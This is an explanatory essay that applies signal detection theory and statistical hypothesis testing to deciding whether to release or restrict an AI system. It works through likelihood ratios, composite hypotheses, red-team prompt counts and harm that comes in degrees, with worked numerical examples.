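# Whether judging an AI system dangerous is truly a binary detection problem

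## What does it mean to treat danger as something to detect?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how to decide from unreliable evidence whether something is present. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published it in 1954 to measure how well electronic receivers picked radio signals out of noise. Psychologists almost immediately adopted it to study perception, and *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) credits a 1966 book by Green and Swets with its spread through psychology. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists some of the questions it fits: whether a cancer is present, whether a suitcase holds explosives, whether a particular person will commit violence. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, and someone has to act before knowing it.

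Deciding whether an AI system is dangerous looks like another detection problem. A developer tests the system and then decides whether to release it to the public. In signal detection terms, the system is either dangerous or safe, but the evaluator cannot directly observe which. The test results provide noisy evidence. The decision-maker then either releases the system or restricts it, by withholding it or by releasing it only with added safeguards or limited access.

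The same clue can come from either state. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure inside the eye. In their invented figures, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. An eye with a reading of 45 must be diseased and one with a reading of 5 must be normal, but a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. So the doctor picks a cutpoint, say 30, and classes every eye at or above it as diseased. A lower cutpoint catches more disease but also wrongly classes more healthy eyes as diseased. Only better evidence, with less overlap, reduces both errors at once. Security officials face the same problem when they use a predictive score to class air passengers as dangerous or non-dangerous. Scurich (2022) points out that the two groups overlap however accurate the score is, so somebody has to choose a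 threshold.

A system is either dangerous or safe, and it can be either released or restricted, so there are four possible outcomes. The two errors are a miss (releasing a dangerous system) and a false alarm (restricting a safe one). The two correct outcomes are a hit (restricting a dangerous system) and what the theory calls a correct rejection (releasing a safe one).

### The rule for choosing

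How much evidence of danger it should take to restrict a system depends partly on the base rate, or prior, which is the probability that the system is dangerous before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the observed result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. In the glaucoma figures, a pressure of 30 is about twice as probable in a diseased eye as in a normal one, so its likelihood ratio is about 2. At a pressure of 20, the ratio is about one half, which is mild evidence of health.

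The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety, so a probability of one in ten becomes odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which convert back into the posterior, the probability of danger given the evidence.

What remains is how bad each mistake would be. Loss is the cost of taking a given action in a given state. The expected loss of an action is its loss averaged over the possible states, each weighted by its probability, and the better action is the one with the lower expected loss. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox turned this into a formula for the cutpoint. In terms of release and restriction it reads:

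Restrict when the likelihood ratio exceeds (false-alarm cost × P(safe)) / (miss cost × P(dangerous)).

Both costs in the formula are net. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (Efendi, Dulek and colleagues, 2026), a review, defines each one as the loss from the wrong action minus the loss from the right action in the same state. The subtraction matters because the right action may also involve a loss. A developer who correctly withholds a dangerous system still gives up whatever good it would have done.

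### The standard case

In the standard case, a small example, one system in ten is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system does 21 units of harm, and releasing a safe one does none. Restricting a system does 1 unit of harm whether it is dangerous or safe.

| Loss | System is dangerous (1 in 10) | System is safe (9 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 21 | 0 |
| Restrict | 1 | 1 |

The net loss from a miss is 21 − 1 = 20, and the net loss from a false alarm is 1 − 0 = 1. The likelihood-ratio threshold is therefore (1 × 0.9) / (20 × 0.1) = 0.45.

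The posterior gives the same answer more directly. If the probability of danger after testing is p, releasing has an expected loss of 21p and restricting has a loss of 1. Restricting is better whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Cutoffs this low are ordinary in medicine. Swets and colleagues, for example, suggest 5% as a plausible probability of breast cancer at which to order further examination.

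A threshold below 1 means that the default is to restrict the system, because the chance of danger without any test is 10%, more than twice the cutoff. Release requires strong enough evidence of safety. A result that leans only slightly towards safety, such as one with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, doesn't change the decision.

Suppose a developer applies the rule to 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. A test gives each system a danger score, and the developer restricts every system the test flags. With the error rates that Swets and colleagues use for mammography, a strict cutpoint flags 80% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the safe ones, while a lenient cutpoint flags 95% of the dangerous systems and 50% of the safe ones.

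| Policy | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems restricted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 2,100 |
| Strict cutpoint | 20 | 180 | 680 |
| Lenient cutpoint | 5 | 450 | 650 |
| Restrict everything | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |

The lenient cutpoint is slightly better, even though it restricts half of all safe systems. Moving from the strict cutpoint to the lenient one flags another 15 of every 100 dangerous systems and another 30 of every 100 safe ones. As a group, the newly flagged systems therefore have a likelihood ratio of 15/30, or 0.5. This is just above 0.45, so restricting them is slightly better than leaving them unrestricted.

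If only one system in a hundred were dangerous, the threshold for the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.45 to 4.95, and the developer would need fairly strong evidence of danger before restricting a system. The posterior cutoff would stay at 1/21 because it depends only on the costs.

### The rule applied to AI

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July preprint, uses this rule to say how much evidence a developer needs before release. The evidence comes from red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to see whether it will produce something harmful. Kaur's two hypotheses are "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk", and the main case is one where testers tried many prompts and got no harmful output.

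Kaur starts from L, how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. The developer should deploy when the posterior odds of elevated risk are at most 1/L. Dividing by the prior odds gives the largest likelihood ratio that justifies deployment, 1/(L × prior odds). With L at 20 and prior odds of 1 to 9, this is 0.45, the threshold of the standard case. In Kaur's own example, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times worse than a delay and starts from even odds, so the threshold is 0.01. The regulator could then allow deployment only if a clean test result were at least a hundred times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. Kaur also converts such thresholds into numbers of test prompts.

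Treating danger as something to detect helps people who disagree about whether a model has had "enough" testing. They can find out whether they disagree about how bad each kind of error would be or about how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing. Swets and colleagues point out that they don't need a figure for how bad each error is, only the ratio between them.

The prior is harder to estimate. A hospital can count how many of its past patients turned out to have cancer, but it is not obvious what a regulator would count for a new kind of AI system. With L held at 20, moving the prior from one in two to one in a hundred raises the threshold from 0.05 to 4.95. At the lower threshold, release needs strong evidence of safety, while at the higher one a developer could release a model despite moderate evidence that it is dangerous. Kaur's regulator has even odds by stipulation.

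The Neyman–Pearson criterion, which Efendi and colleagues also review, is a standard way to do without a prior. The decision-maker caps the probability of a false alarm and then catches as many dangerous cases as the cap allows. The best rule is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Someone still has to choose the cap, though, and the method still sorts every case into the same two classes.

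### What the rule assumes

The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who disagrees with the rule must dispute the prior or at least one of the rule's four assumptions.

- Each class gives one known distribution of evidence. Efendi and colleagues assign a single probability distribution to each hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is one divided by the other at the observed result. Kaur does the same by giving the elevated-risk class one rate of harmful output and the acceptable-risk class one lower rate, half as high in the main examples. Two dangerous systems may get different scores by luck, but their chances of any given score are identical.
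- Loss depends only on the action and the class. Every release of a dangerous system costs 21, whether the system would have helped a few fraudsters or a maker of nerve gas.
- There are two actions. The developer cannot order another month of tests or release the system to a thousand users first. Restricting may cover many measures in practice, but here they count as one action with one price.
- A system belongs to one class or the other before anyone looks. Parasuraman and colleagues describe this as a division of the world into categories that do not overlap. It comes easily in a laboratory, where the experimenter can declare that a line at 90 degrees is the signal and lines at other angles are noise. Outside the laboratory, they argue, what counts as a signal often shifts with context and over time, and their fuzzy version of the theory lets an event belong to the signal class by degrees.

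The evidence for two classes can overlap even when the classes do not. Healthy and diseased eyes can have the same pressure readings, but in the standard model each eye either has glaucoma or does not. Likewise, a posterior of 30% means that the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is wholly in the dangerous class, not that the system is 30% dangerous. Detection theory helps a great deal when an evaluator does not know which class a system is in, but much less when the evaluator knows all about the system and still cannot say whether it counts as dangerous.

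### Two actions are not two states

Danger need not be a yes-or-no matter just because the decision about release often is. The number of actions open to the decision-maker does not limit the number of states the system might really be in, or vice versa.

A familiar medical decision involves two possible states and three possible actions. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a patient either has a disease or does not, and the physician can withhold treatment, order a test or treat immediately. Two cutoffs on the probability of disease determine which option to choose. Swets and colleagues likewise note that a diagnostician may have a graded set of actions and set two or three thresholds at once.

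The opposite case, with more states than actions, matters more for AI. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the example of a commuter who can cycle to work or drive. There is a 50% chance of sun, a 25% chance of light rain and a 25% chance of heavy rain. Cycling is worth 100 points in sun, −10 in light rain and −90 in heavy rain. Driving is worth −50 points in sun and 100 in any rain. Both options average 25 points.

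The commuter needs to distinguish light rain from heavy rain, even though driving is the better choice in both. If the two were combined into a single "rain" state, meaning "a day on which one ought to drive", the probability of that state would not be enough to determine the right decision. Suppose a forecast leaves the chance of rain at 50% but rules out heavy rain. Cycling rises to an average of 45 points and driving stays at 25, so the commuter should cycle. If the forecast instead rules out light rain, cycling drops to 5 points and the commuter should drive.

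Lumping light and heavy rain together would have done no harm if no forecast could distinguish them. The commuter could then have given all rain its average value of −50 and used only two states. A developer who can only release or restrict a system is in the same position. "Dangerous" may be a good name for the systems that ought to be restricted, but if those systems differ in how much harm they would do, and tests provide some evidence of which would do more, then the probability that a system is dangerous is not enough to decide whether to release it.

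## What if "dangerous" covers many different systems?

The standard rule assumes that every dangerous system has the same chance of producing a given test result, which is rarely realistic. One chatbot might give harmful instructions once in a hundred attempts and another once in a thousand, and the second is far more likely to get through a test without giving any.

Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it fixes the probability of every possible result, and composite if it covers many states that give different probabilities. In his textbook *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, Lehmann (1959) considers the problem of testing one simple hypothesis against another "mainly of theoretical interest", because in most applications the unknown quantity can take a range of values. If "dangerous" is composite, it has no single likelihood, so its likelihood ratio against "safe" is undefined until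 someone chooses how to combine the cases.

### 520 prompts and no harmful output

Suppose a red team tries 520 prompts on a system and gets no harmful output. (AdvBench, a widely used public set of adversarial prompts, has 520.) Suppose also that a safe system has a harm rate of 0.0001, or one harmful output per 10,000 prompts, while some dangerous systems have a harm rate of 0.01 and others 0.001. If the prompts are independent, the chance of getting no harmful output is (1 − harm rate)^520.

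| System | Harm rate | Chance of a clean result | Likelihood ratio against "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.0001 | 94.9% | |
| Dangerous, 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 59.4% | 0.63 |
| Dangerous, 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.006 |

The clean result all but rules out the 1-in-100 system but is only weak evidence against the 1-in-1,000 system. With the standard case's losses and base rate, the developer should restrict the system when the likelihood ratio is above 0.45. The ratio is above that threshold for the 1-in-1,000 system and far below it for the 1-in-100 system.

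For simplicity, we assume that releasing either kind of dangerous system does 21 units of harm, as before, although a system that slips more often might well do more.

### Averaging over the cases

The most direct approach is to give each dangerous case a weight, equal to its share of all dangerous systems, and take the average:

P(result | dangerous) = w₁ × P(result | case 1) + w₂ × P(result | case 2) + …

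This average is the marginal likelihood, and the ratio of two hypotheses' marginal likelihoods is a Bayes factor. If "safe" covers only one case, its marginal likelihood is its ordinary likelihood. Averaging turns a composite hypothesis into a simple one, and the rest of the method stays the same. Schniter (2002), in the university handout *Composite Hypothesis Tests*, compares the ratio of marginal likelihoods with the same threshold used for simple hypotheses.

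With equal weights on the two dangerous cases, the Bayes factor is 0.32 and the developer should release the system. With a weight of 10% on the 1-in-100 systems and 90% on the 1-in-1,000 systems, the Bayes factor is 0.56 and the developer should restrict the system. The test result, costs and base rate are the same in both calculations.

Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. With equal weights, 50 of the dangerous systems are 1-in-100 systems and 50 are 1-in-1,000 systems. About 854 safe systems pass the test, along with 30 of the 1-in-1,000 systems and usually none of the 1-in-100 systems. So 3.4% of the systems that pass are dangerous, which is below the 4.8% cutoff. If 10% of the dangerous systems are 1-in-100 systems and 90% are 1-in-1,000 systems, about 54 dangerous systems pass and the share is 5.9%, which is above the cutoff.

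The test is good at catching very leaky systems, so a clean result is more reassuring when more of the dangerous systems are very leaky. The developer should then be more willing to release the system.

The weights are a second prior, which describes what a system is probably like if it is dangerous. Estimating them is at least as hard as estimating the base rate. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, advise checking how sensitive a conclusion is to its priors. Here, release is the better choice whenever the 1-in-100 systems make up more than about 28% of dangerous systems. Two evaluators who put that share at 40% and 80% would both choose release and need not settle their disagreement, but if their estimates were 20% and 40%, they would reach different decisions and would have to settle it.

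Fowlie (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*, suggests that people who don't want to assign probabilities to hypotheses can use the weights to express which cases the test should be best at detecting. For a given average false-alarm rate, the Bayes factor then gives the highest average detection rate. Fowlie warns that these averages don't generally match any error rate one could observe in the long run. In the 520-prompt example, a developer who releases every system with a clean result would miss 0.5% of one kind of dangerous system and 59% of the other, which averages to 30% with equal weights.

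Averaging also changes how evidence from successive tests combines. For simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratios of two independent tests multiply. Here, if the developer runs another 520 prompts and again gets no harmful output, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.20, not the 0.10 that comes from multiplying 0.32 by itself. The first test has already ruled out nearly all the 1-in-100 systems, so the remaining dangerous systems are mostly 1-in-1,000 systems, and the second test has a weaker likelihood ratio of about 0.62. Reusing the first test's ratio for each later clean test therefore overstates how safe the system is.

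### The best-fitting case

The generalized likelihood ratio avoids weights. The evaluator takes the dangerous case that makes the observed result most probable and compares it with the safe case that does the same:

Generalized likelihood ratio = (highest P(result) among dangerous cases) / (highest P(result) among safe cases)

For the clean test, the best-fitting dangerous case is the 1-in-1,000 system, so the ratio is 0.63 and the developer restricts. A Bayes factor compares the average model in each class, while the generalized likelihood ratio compares the best one (Nowak, 2010, *Composite Hypothesis Testing*).

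A maximum can't be lower than an average of the same numbers, so when "safe" is a single case, the generalized ratio is at least as high as the Bayes factor, whatever the weights. Using the generalized ratio with the same threshold makes the developer more cautious, even though no one has decided that misses are worse than previously thought.

The 0.45 threshold doesn't strictly apply to this ratio either, because it minimises expected loss when the top of the ratio is a probability. Here the top is not a probability, because the best-fitting case can change with the result. The 1-in-1,000 system fits best for up to two harmful outputs, and the 1-in-100 system fits best for three or more. The best-fitting likelihoods for every possible number of harmful outputs add up to about 1.88, whereas probabilities would add up to 1. Schniter notes that the method is not optimal in either the Bayesian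 or the Neyman–Pearson sense, but typically performs well.

The choice of method matters less as evidence accumulates. In *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses*, Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2012) studied tests that continue until the evidence is strong enough, with one safe case and a finite list of alternatives. They found that tests using either averaged or best-fit ratios come close to the smallest possible expected number of observations as the permitted error rates approach zero, whatever the weights. In the red-team example, the decision still depends on the method after 520 trials. After 887 clean trials, even the 1-in-1,000 system's ratio would be below 0.45, so anyone using either method, with any weights, would release the system.

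### The worst case

A third approach is to prepare for the dangerous system that is hardest to detect. Song, Dulek and Gezici (2025), in *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework*, describe how this works when the decision-maker has capped the false-alarm rate. Each possible test has some dangerous case that it is worst at detecting. The decision-maker picks the test whose detection rate in its own worst case is highest:

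Choose the test that maximises (lowest detection rate among dangerous cases), subject to false-alarm rate ≤ cap

Statisticians call this a minimax or maximin test, depending on whether they count errors or detections. They first find the least favourable prior, the set of weights that makes the dangerous class hardest to tell from the safe one. They then average the dangerous systems' likelihoods with those weights and apply the ordinary likelihood-ratio test. In the example, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on the 1-in-1,000 system, so the ratio for a clean result is again 0.63.

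| Method | Likelihood ratio for a clean result | Decision at a threshold of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weights 50% and 50% | 0.32 | Release |
| Average, weights 10% and 90% | 0.56 | Restrict |
| Best-fitting case | 0.63 | Restrict |
| Worst case | 0.63 | Restrict |

The best-fit and worst-case methods agree here only because the result was clean. After three or more harmful outputs, the best-fit method would use the 1-in-100 system, but the worst-case method would still use the 1-in-1,000 system because its least favourable prior does not depend on the result.

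Worst-case reasoning makes sense when nobody can defend a set of weights, or when someone may be deliberately choosing the hardest case. Its results depend heavily on where the dangerous class begins. If the class included a system with a harm rate of 0.0002, twice the safe rate, the worst-case ratio for 520 clean prompts would be 0.95, which is almost no evidence. If it included every rate above 0.0001, no number of clean trials would be enough. A developer who uses this method therefore has to leave a gap between "safe" and "dangerous", and the size of that gap largely determines how much testing is needed.

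Song and colleagues also describe a compromise, the restricted Neyman–Pearson approach. The decision-maker maximises the average detection rate under an uncertain prior while keeping the detection rate for each case at or above a set minimum. This seems sensible for an evaluator who has some idea of the weights but doesn't want to rely on them entirely.

### One test that is best against every case

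Among all tests with the same cap on false alarms, one sometimes has the highest detection rate for every dangerous case. Such a test is called uniformly most powerful, and finding it doesn't require weighting the dangerous cases.

The classic condition for a uniformly most powerful test to exist is a monotone likelihood ratio. Suppose that systems differ in one quantity, θ, such as the harm rate, and that the evidence can be summarized by one number, T, such as the count of harmful outputs. The likelihood ratio is monotone if, for any two values of θ, the probability of the evidence at the higher value divided by its probability at the lower value never falls as T rises. *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (Karlin and Rubin, 1956) lists the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions among the families with this property.

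Red-team counts follow a binomial distribution if the trials are independent. Each additional harmful output then multiplies the likelihood ratio by p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁)), where p₁ is the dangerous rate and p₀ the safe rate. In the example, this factor is about 10 for the 1-in-1,000 system and about 101 for the 1-in-100 system. The factor is above 1 whenever p₁ > p₀, so a higher count is always stronger evidence for the dangerous rate.

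The Karlin–Rubin theorem says that, under a monotone likelihood ratio, the uniformly most powerful test of "θ is at most θ₀" against "θ is above θ₀" is to restrict when T is above a cutoff. Lehmann's proof is short:

1. Pick any one dangerous value θ₁ above θ₀. The best test against it restricts when the likelihood ratio of θ₁ to θ₀ is high enough.
2. Because that ratio rises with T, restricting when the ratio is high amounts to restricting when T is high.
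3. The false-alarm cap sets the cutoff on T, and the false-alarm rate at θ₀ doesn't depend on θ₁. The same test is therefore best against every other dangerous value too.
4. Systems safer than θ₀ trigger the test less often, so the cap holds for them as well.

(When T can take only whole-number values, hitting the cap exactly may require a random choice at the cutoff.)

In the example, a developer who restricts a system after any harmful output restricts 5.1% of safe systems. This test catches 99.5% of the 1-in-100 systems and 41% of the 1-in-1,000 systems. No other test with the same false-alarm rate catches a larger share of either.

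The theorem shows how to rank the results, but it doesn't settle the argument about weights. The evaluators already agreed that more harmful outputs are worse, and they disagree about whether zero is good enough. With equal weights, the cutoff that minimises expected loss is one harmful output, so the evaluators should release a system that produces none. With weights of 10% and 90%, the best policy is to restrict the system whatever the count, because even zero harmful outputs on 520 prompts is too little evidence to justify release. Fowlie makes the corresponding point about Bayes factors, which still depend on the priors when a uniformly most powerful test exists.

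### When danger lies in several directions

Monotone likelihood ratios require a single scale. But systems can be dangerous in different ways, so the best test against one dangerous system may be a poor test against another.

Suppose a test gives each system a hacking score and a chemistry score, which measures help with chemical weapons. For safe systems, the two scores are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Some dangerous systems average 2 on chemistry and 0 on hacking, and others average the reverse. The developer is willing to restrict 5% of safe systems.

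| Restrict when | Chemistry-dangerous systems caught | Hacking-dangerous systems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry score is above 1.64 | 64% | 5% |
| Hacking score is above 1.64 | 5% | 64% |
| Either score is above 1.95 | 53% | 53% |
| Sum of the scores is above 2.33 | 41% | 41% |

The best possible test for chemistry-dangerous systems does not use the hacking score, because that score has the same distribution in safe and chemistry-dangerous systems. This test catches 64% of chemistry-dangerous systems, and any test that also used the hacking score would catch fewer. The same holds for hacking-dangerous systems, with the two scores swapped. No test catches 64% of both kinds, so no test is uniformly most powerful.

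Nowak shows the same problem in general form. When the unknown departure from safety has several components, the best test weights each piece of evidence according to the direction of the departure, so the evaluator can't calculate the weights without already knowing that direction. Even with a single score, if a departure could push it up or down, no single test is best for both, because high scores are evidence of an upward shift and low scores of a downward one.

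The evaluator must then choose again among averages, best fits and worst cases. Under the generalized likelihood ratio, the evaluator in this example restricts a system when either score is above 1.95. This rule catches fewer chemistry-dangerous systems than a pure chemistry test would, but many more hacking-dangerous ones. An evaluator who knew that most dangerous systems were chemistry-dangerous could catch more on average by lowering the chemistry cutoff and raising the hacking cutoff.

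### How many clean trials are enough?

Kaur, who works at the laboratory of a security company, APIsec, avoids composite hypotheses by comparing a single dangerous harm rate, p, with half that rate, to match the 50% reduction that, according to Kaur, safety reports most often claim. The number of clean trials needed to bring the likelihood ratio down to a threshold τ is then

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]

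For Kaur's regulator, with a cost ratio of 100 to 1 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01.

| Harm rate of the dangerous system | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The number of trials needed grows about tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough for only the top row. Kaur also calculates a limit for any given budget. With at most 100,000 trials, for example, a clean result can't halve the odds of danger if the dangerous harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

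This calculation is useful, but its three rows don't share a definition of "safe". The safe system in the top row has a harm rate of 1 in 200, five times that of the dangerous system in the middle row. If the safe rate were 1 in 10,000 throughout, the top two figures would fall to about 460 and 5,100. The bottom row would make no sense, because its "dangerous" system would have the same harm rate as the safe one. Kaur's figures show how hard it is to tell a given harm rate from half that rate. A developer who wants to know whether a system is dangerous still has to decide which harm rates count as dangerous.

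The calculation also assumes that trials are approximately independent, which Kaur acknowledges is often untrue. Benchmark prompts often come in families built from the same template, and a system that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough approximation, this raises the equal-weights Bayes factor in the example from 0.32 to 0.54, so the developer should restrict the system after all.

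Trials are even less likely to be independent when an expert adapts each attack to the responses to earlier ones. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, but one trial need not be weak evidence. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. That is much stronger evidence of safety than 520 clean benchmark prompts provide against a 1-in-1,000 system. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. The example shows that a harm rate depends on the test procedure as well as on the system.

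### Safe systems differ too

"Safe" is also a composite hypothesis. Some acceptable systems might have a harm rate of 0.0001 and others 0.0005, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio must combine the rates of safe systems in the same way that the numerator combines those of dangerous ones. The closest pair in the example is a safe system at 0.0005 and a dangerous one at 0.001. For that pair, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.63 when every safe system has a rate of 0.0001.

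Song and colleagues say the usual way to cap false alarms is to make the cap hold for every safe case, but they also give a rule for capping the average. An average cap would allow a developer to restrict one unusual group of safe systems very often if the group was small, and the makers of those systems would probably object.

A test can also reverse the burden of proof. *Theory of Statistics* (Mackey, Yan and Sesia, 2015) gives the example of a factory that wants to show its light bulbs are good. The starting hypothesis is that the share of bad bulbs is at least some limit, and the factory needs evidence against it. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on a share exactly at the limit. The best test passes the batch when the sample contains few enough bad bulbs, and a batch worse than the limit is even less likely to pass than one at the limit.

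For an AI system, this means capping the chance of releasing a dangerous one. If "dangerous" means any harm rate of 0.001 or more, and the chance of release must stay below 5%, the developer needs 2,995 clean trials, a figure that Kaur also gives. The developer doesn't have to specify how common each kind of dangerous system is, because those with higher harm rates are easier to catch. But the cap limits only misses, and safe systems can also fail the test. A system with a harm rate of 0.0001 has a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a harmful output, and one with a rate of 0.0005, which also counts as safe, has a 22% chance.

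## What if danger comes in degrees?

So far, every dangerous system has done the same 21 units of harm once released, even in the red-team example, where some were easier for a test to catch than others. In practice, one system might help a few people write convincing scam emails and another might help someone shut down a power grid. To allow for this, an evaluator can replace the two classes with a number, h, for the harm that a system's release would cause. The evaluator doesn't know h, but the evidence makes some values more probable than others.

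### Averaging over the harm

The decision rule is the same as in the standard case, except that the average now runs over every possible value of h:

Expected loss of an action = ∫ L(action, h) × p(h | evidence) dh

Here L(action, h) is the loss from the action when the harm is h, and p(h | evidence) is the posterior over a range of harms instead of two classes. The Bayes rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss.

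With two actions, only the difference between their losses matters. Let D(h) = L(release, h) − L(restrict, h), which is how much worse it is to release a system of harm h than to restrict it. The developer should restrict when the expected value of D(h) is positive. If the loss from restricting is always 1, as in the standard case, D(h) is h − 1, and the developer should restrict whenever the expected harm is above 1. The break-even point, the degree of harm at which releasing and restricting have equal losses, is also 1. In the standard case, h can only be 0 or 21, which gives the cutoff of 1/21.

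Lehmann regards losses that vary like this as typical of two-way decisions, such as whether to accept a batch of manufactured goods or whether an experimental aeroplane is ready for flight testing. The loss from a wrong decision usually grows with the distance between the true value and the line. He assigns each type of error one fixed loss as a simplification, because that leaves only two error probabilities to consider.

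### When the probability of danger is enough

An evaluator who wants to keep two classes can draw a line at some harm K, call everything above it dangerous, and report the probability that h is above K. This probability is enough to decide only if D(h) is a step at the line, with one constant value above it and another below. Suppose D(h) is a above the line and −b below it. If p is the probability of being above the line, the expected difference in loss is

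a × p − b × (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above b / (a + b). With a = 20 and b = 1, the cutoff is 1/21 again.

If D(h) varies above the line, p alone is not enough to decide whether to release a system. With the line at 10, a 3% chance of harm 15 gives an expected harm of 0.45, which favours release, while a 3% chance of harm 100 gives an expected harm of 3, which favours restriction. Variation below the line causes the same problem, because a system certain to do no harm and one certain to do 9 units of harm both have a zero chance of being "dangerous".

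*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) compares the expected impact above a line with a common shortcut, multiplying the probability of crossing the line by the impact at the line. The two are equal only if the impact is constant above the line. Taleb likens the shortcut to a health insurance policy that pays a lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

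The size of the mistake depends on how common extreme outcomes are. For a bell curve and a line that is crossed one time in a hundred, the true figure is about 15% higher than the shortcut, an error many people could accept. The error can be much larger for a Pareto distribution, where the chance of harm exceeding a level x, given that it is above K, is (K/x)^α. The lower the tail index α, the more common extreme harms are. With a tail index of 1.1, the true figure is 11 times the shortcut, however high the line is.

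The probability of danger can fall while the expected harm stays the same. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. Suppose two systems each have an expected harm of 10, and harm above 10 counts as dangerous. If the evaluator is moderately uncertain about the first system's harm (a spread parameter of 1), the chance that it is dangerous is 31%. If the evaluator is much more uncertain about the second (a spread parameter of 4), the chance is only 2.3%, because most of its expected harm comes from a small chance of extreme harm. An evaluator using the 4.8% cutoff would restrict the first system and release the second because they know less about it, although each system's expected harm is ten times the loss from restricting it.

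### Three systems

Suppose a developer has to decide about three systems. Restricting any of them costs 1, and "dangerous" means harm above 10.

| System | What release would do | Chance of harm above 10 | 4.8% cutoff | Expected harm | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% chance of harm 15, otherwise none | 5% | Restrict | 0.75 | Release |
| B | 3% chance of harm 100, otherwise none | 3% | Release | 3 | Restrict |
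| C | Certain harm of 9 | 0% | Release | 9 | Restrict |

The cutoff leads to the wrong action in all three cases. Its total expected loss is 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, compared with 2.75 for the best actions. Releasing all three without testing would have had an expected loss of 12.75.

The decision about System C is the easiest to fix. A line at 10 makes little sense when restriction is worthwhile at a harm of 1, so suppose the developer moves the line to that break-even point. System C is then certain to count as dangerous, so the developer applying the cutoff restricts it. But A still has a 5% chance of being above the line and B a 3% chance, so the developer still restricts A and releases B.

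Changing the cutoff doesn't help either. The developer could recalculate the 4.8% figure, which assumed a loss of 21 from a miss, for these three systems. But with the line at 1, A is more likely than B to be dangerous, so any cutoff low enough to restrict B also restricts A. A line between 15 and 100 would separate them, but C would then count as safe again. No combination of line and cutoff gives the right result for all three systems.

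### Why a single cutoff can still be best

Despite these examples, a yes-or-no rule is often the best possible rule for a continuous state, as long as the cutoff applies to the evidence and is in the right place.

Two conditions are sufficient. The evidence must be a single score with a monotone likelihood ratio in h, so that a higher score always favours a more harmful system over a less harmful one. And D(h) must change sign only once, so that releasing is better below the break-even point and restricting is better above it. Karlin and Rubin proved that single-cutoff rules are then "essentially complete", which means that for any other rule there is a cutoff rule that does at least as well at every value of h. Lehmann gives a proof for two actions that builds on the theorem about uniformly most powerful tests:

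1. Take any rule and find how often it restricts a system exactly at the break-even point. Choose the cutoff that restricts such a system equally often.
2. By the earlier theorem, the cutoff rule restricts every system above the break-even point at least as often as the other rule does. It also restricts every system below that point no more often.
3. Restricting is the better action above the break-even point, and releasing is the better action below it. The cutoff rule therefore has an expected loss no higher than the other rule's, whatever the harm.

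The proof uses the sign of D(h) but not its size. Two evaluators who disagree widely about how likely a severe accident is and how bad it would be could still agree that the best rule is to restrict above some score, though they would disagree about which score.

For example, suppose a test consists of five hazardous tasks, and more harmful systems are better at them.

| Harm if released | Share of systems | Chance of completing each task |
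|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 50% |
| 50 | 1% | 70% |

If the tasks are independent, the number completed has a binomial distribution, and the evaluator can calculate the posterior for each result.

| Tasks completed | Share of systems | Expected harm | Chance of harm above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 0.09 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.40 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 1.42 | 0.8% |
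| 3 | 8.5% | 3.56 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 7.59 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.6 | 25% |

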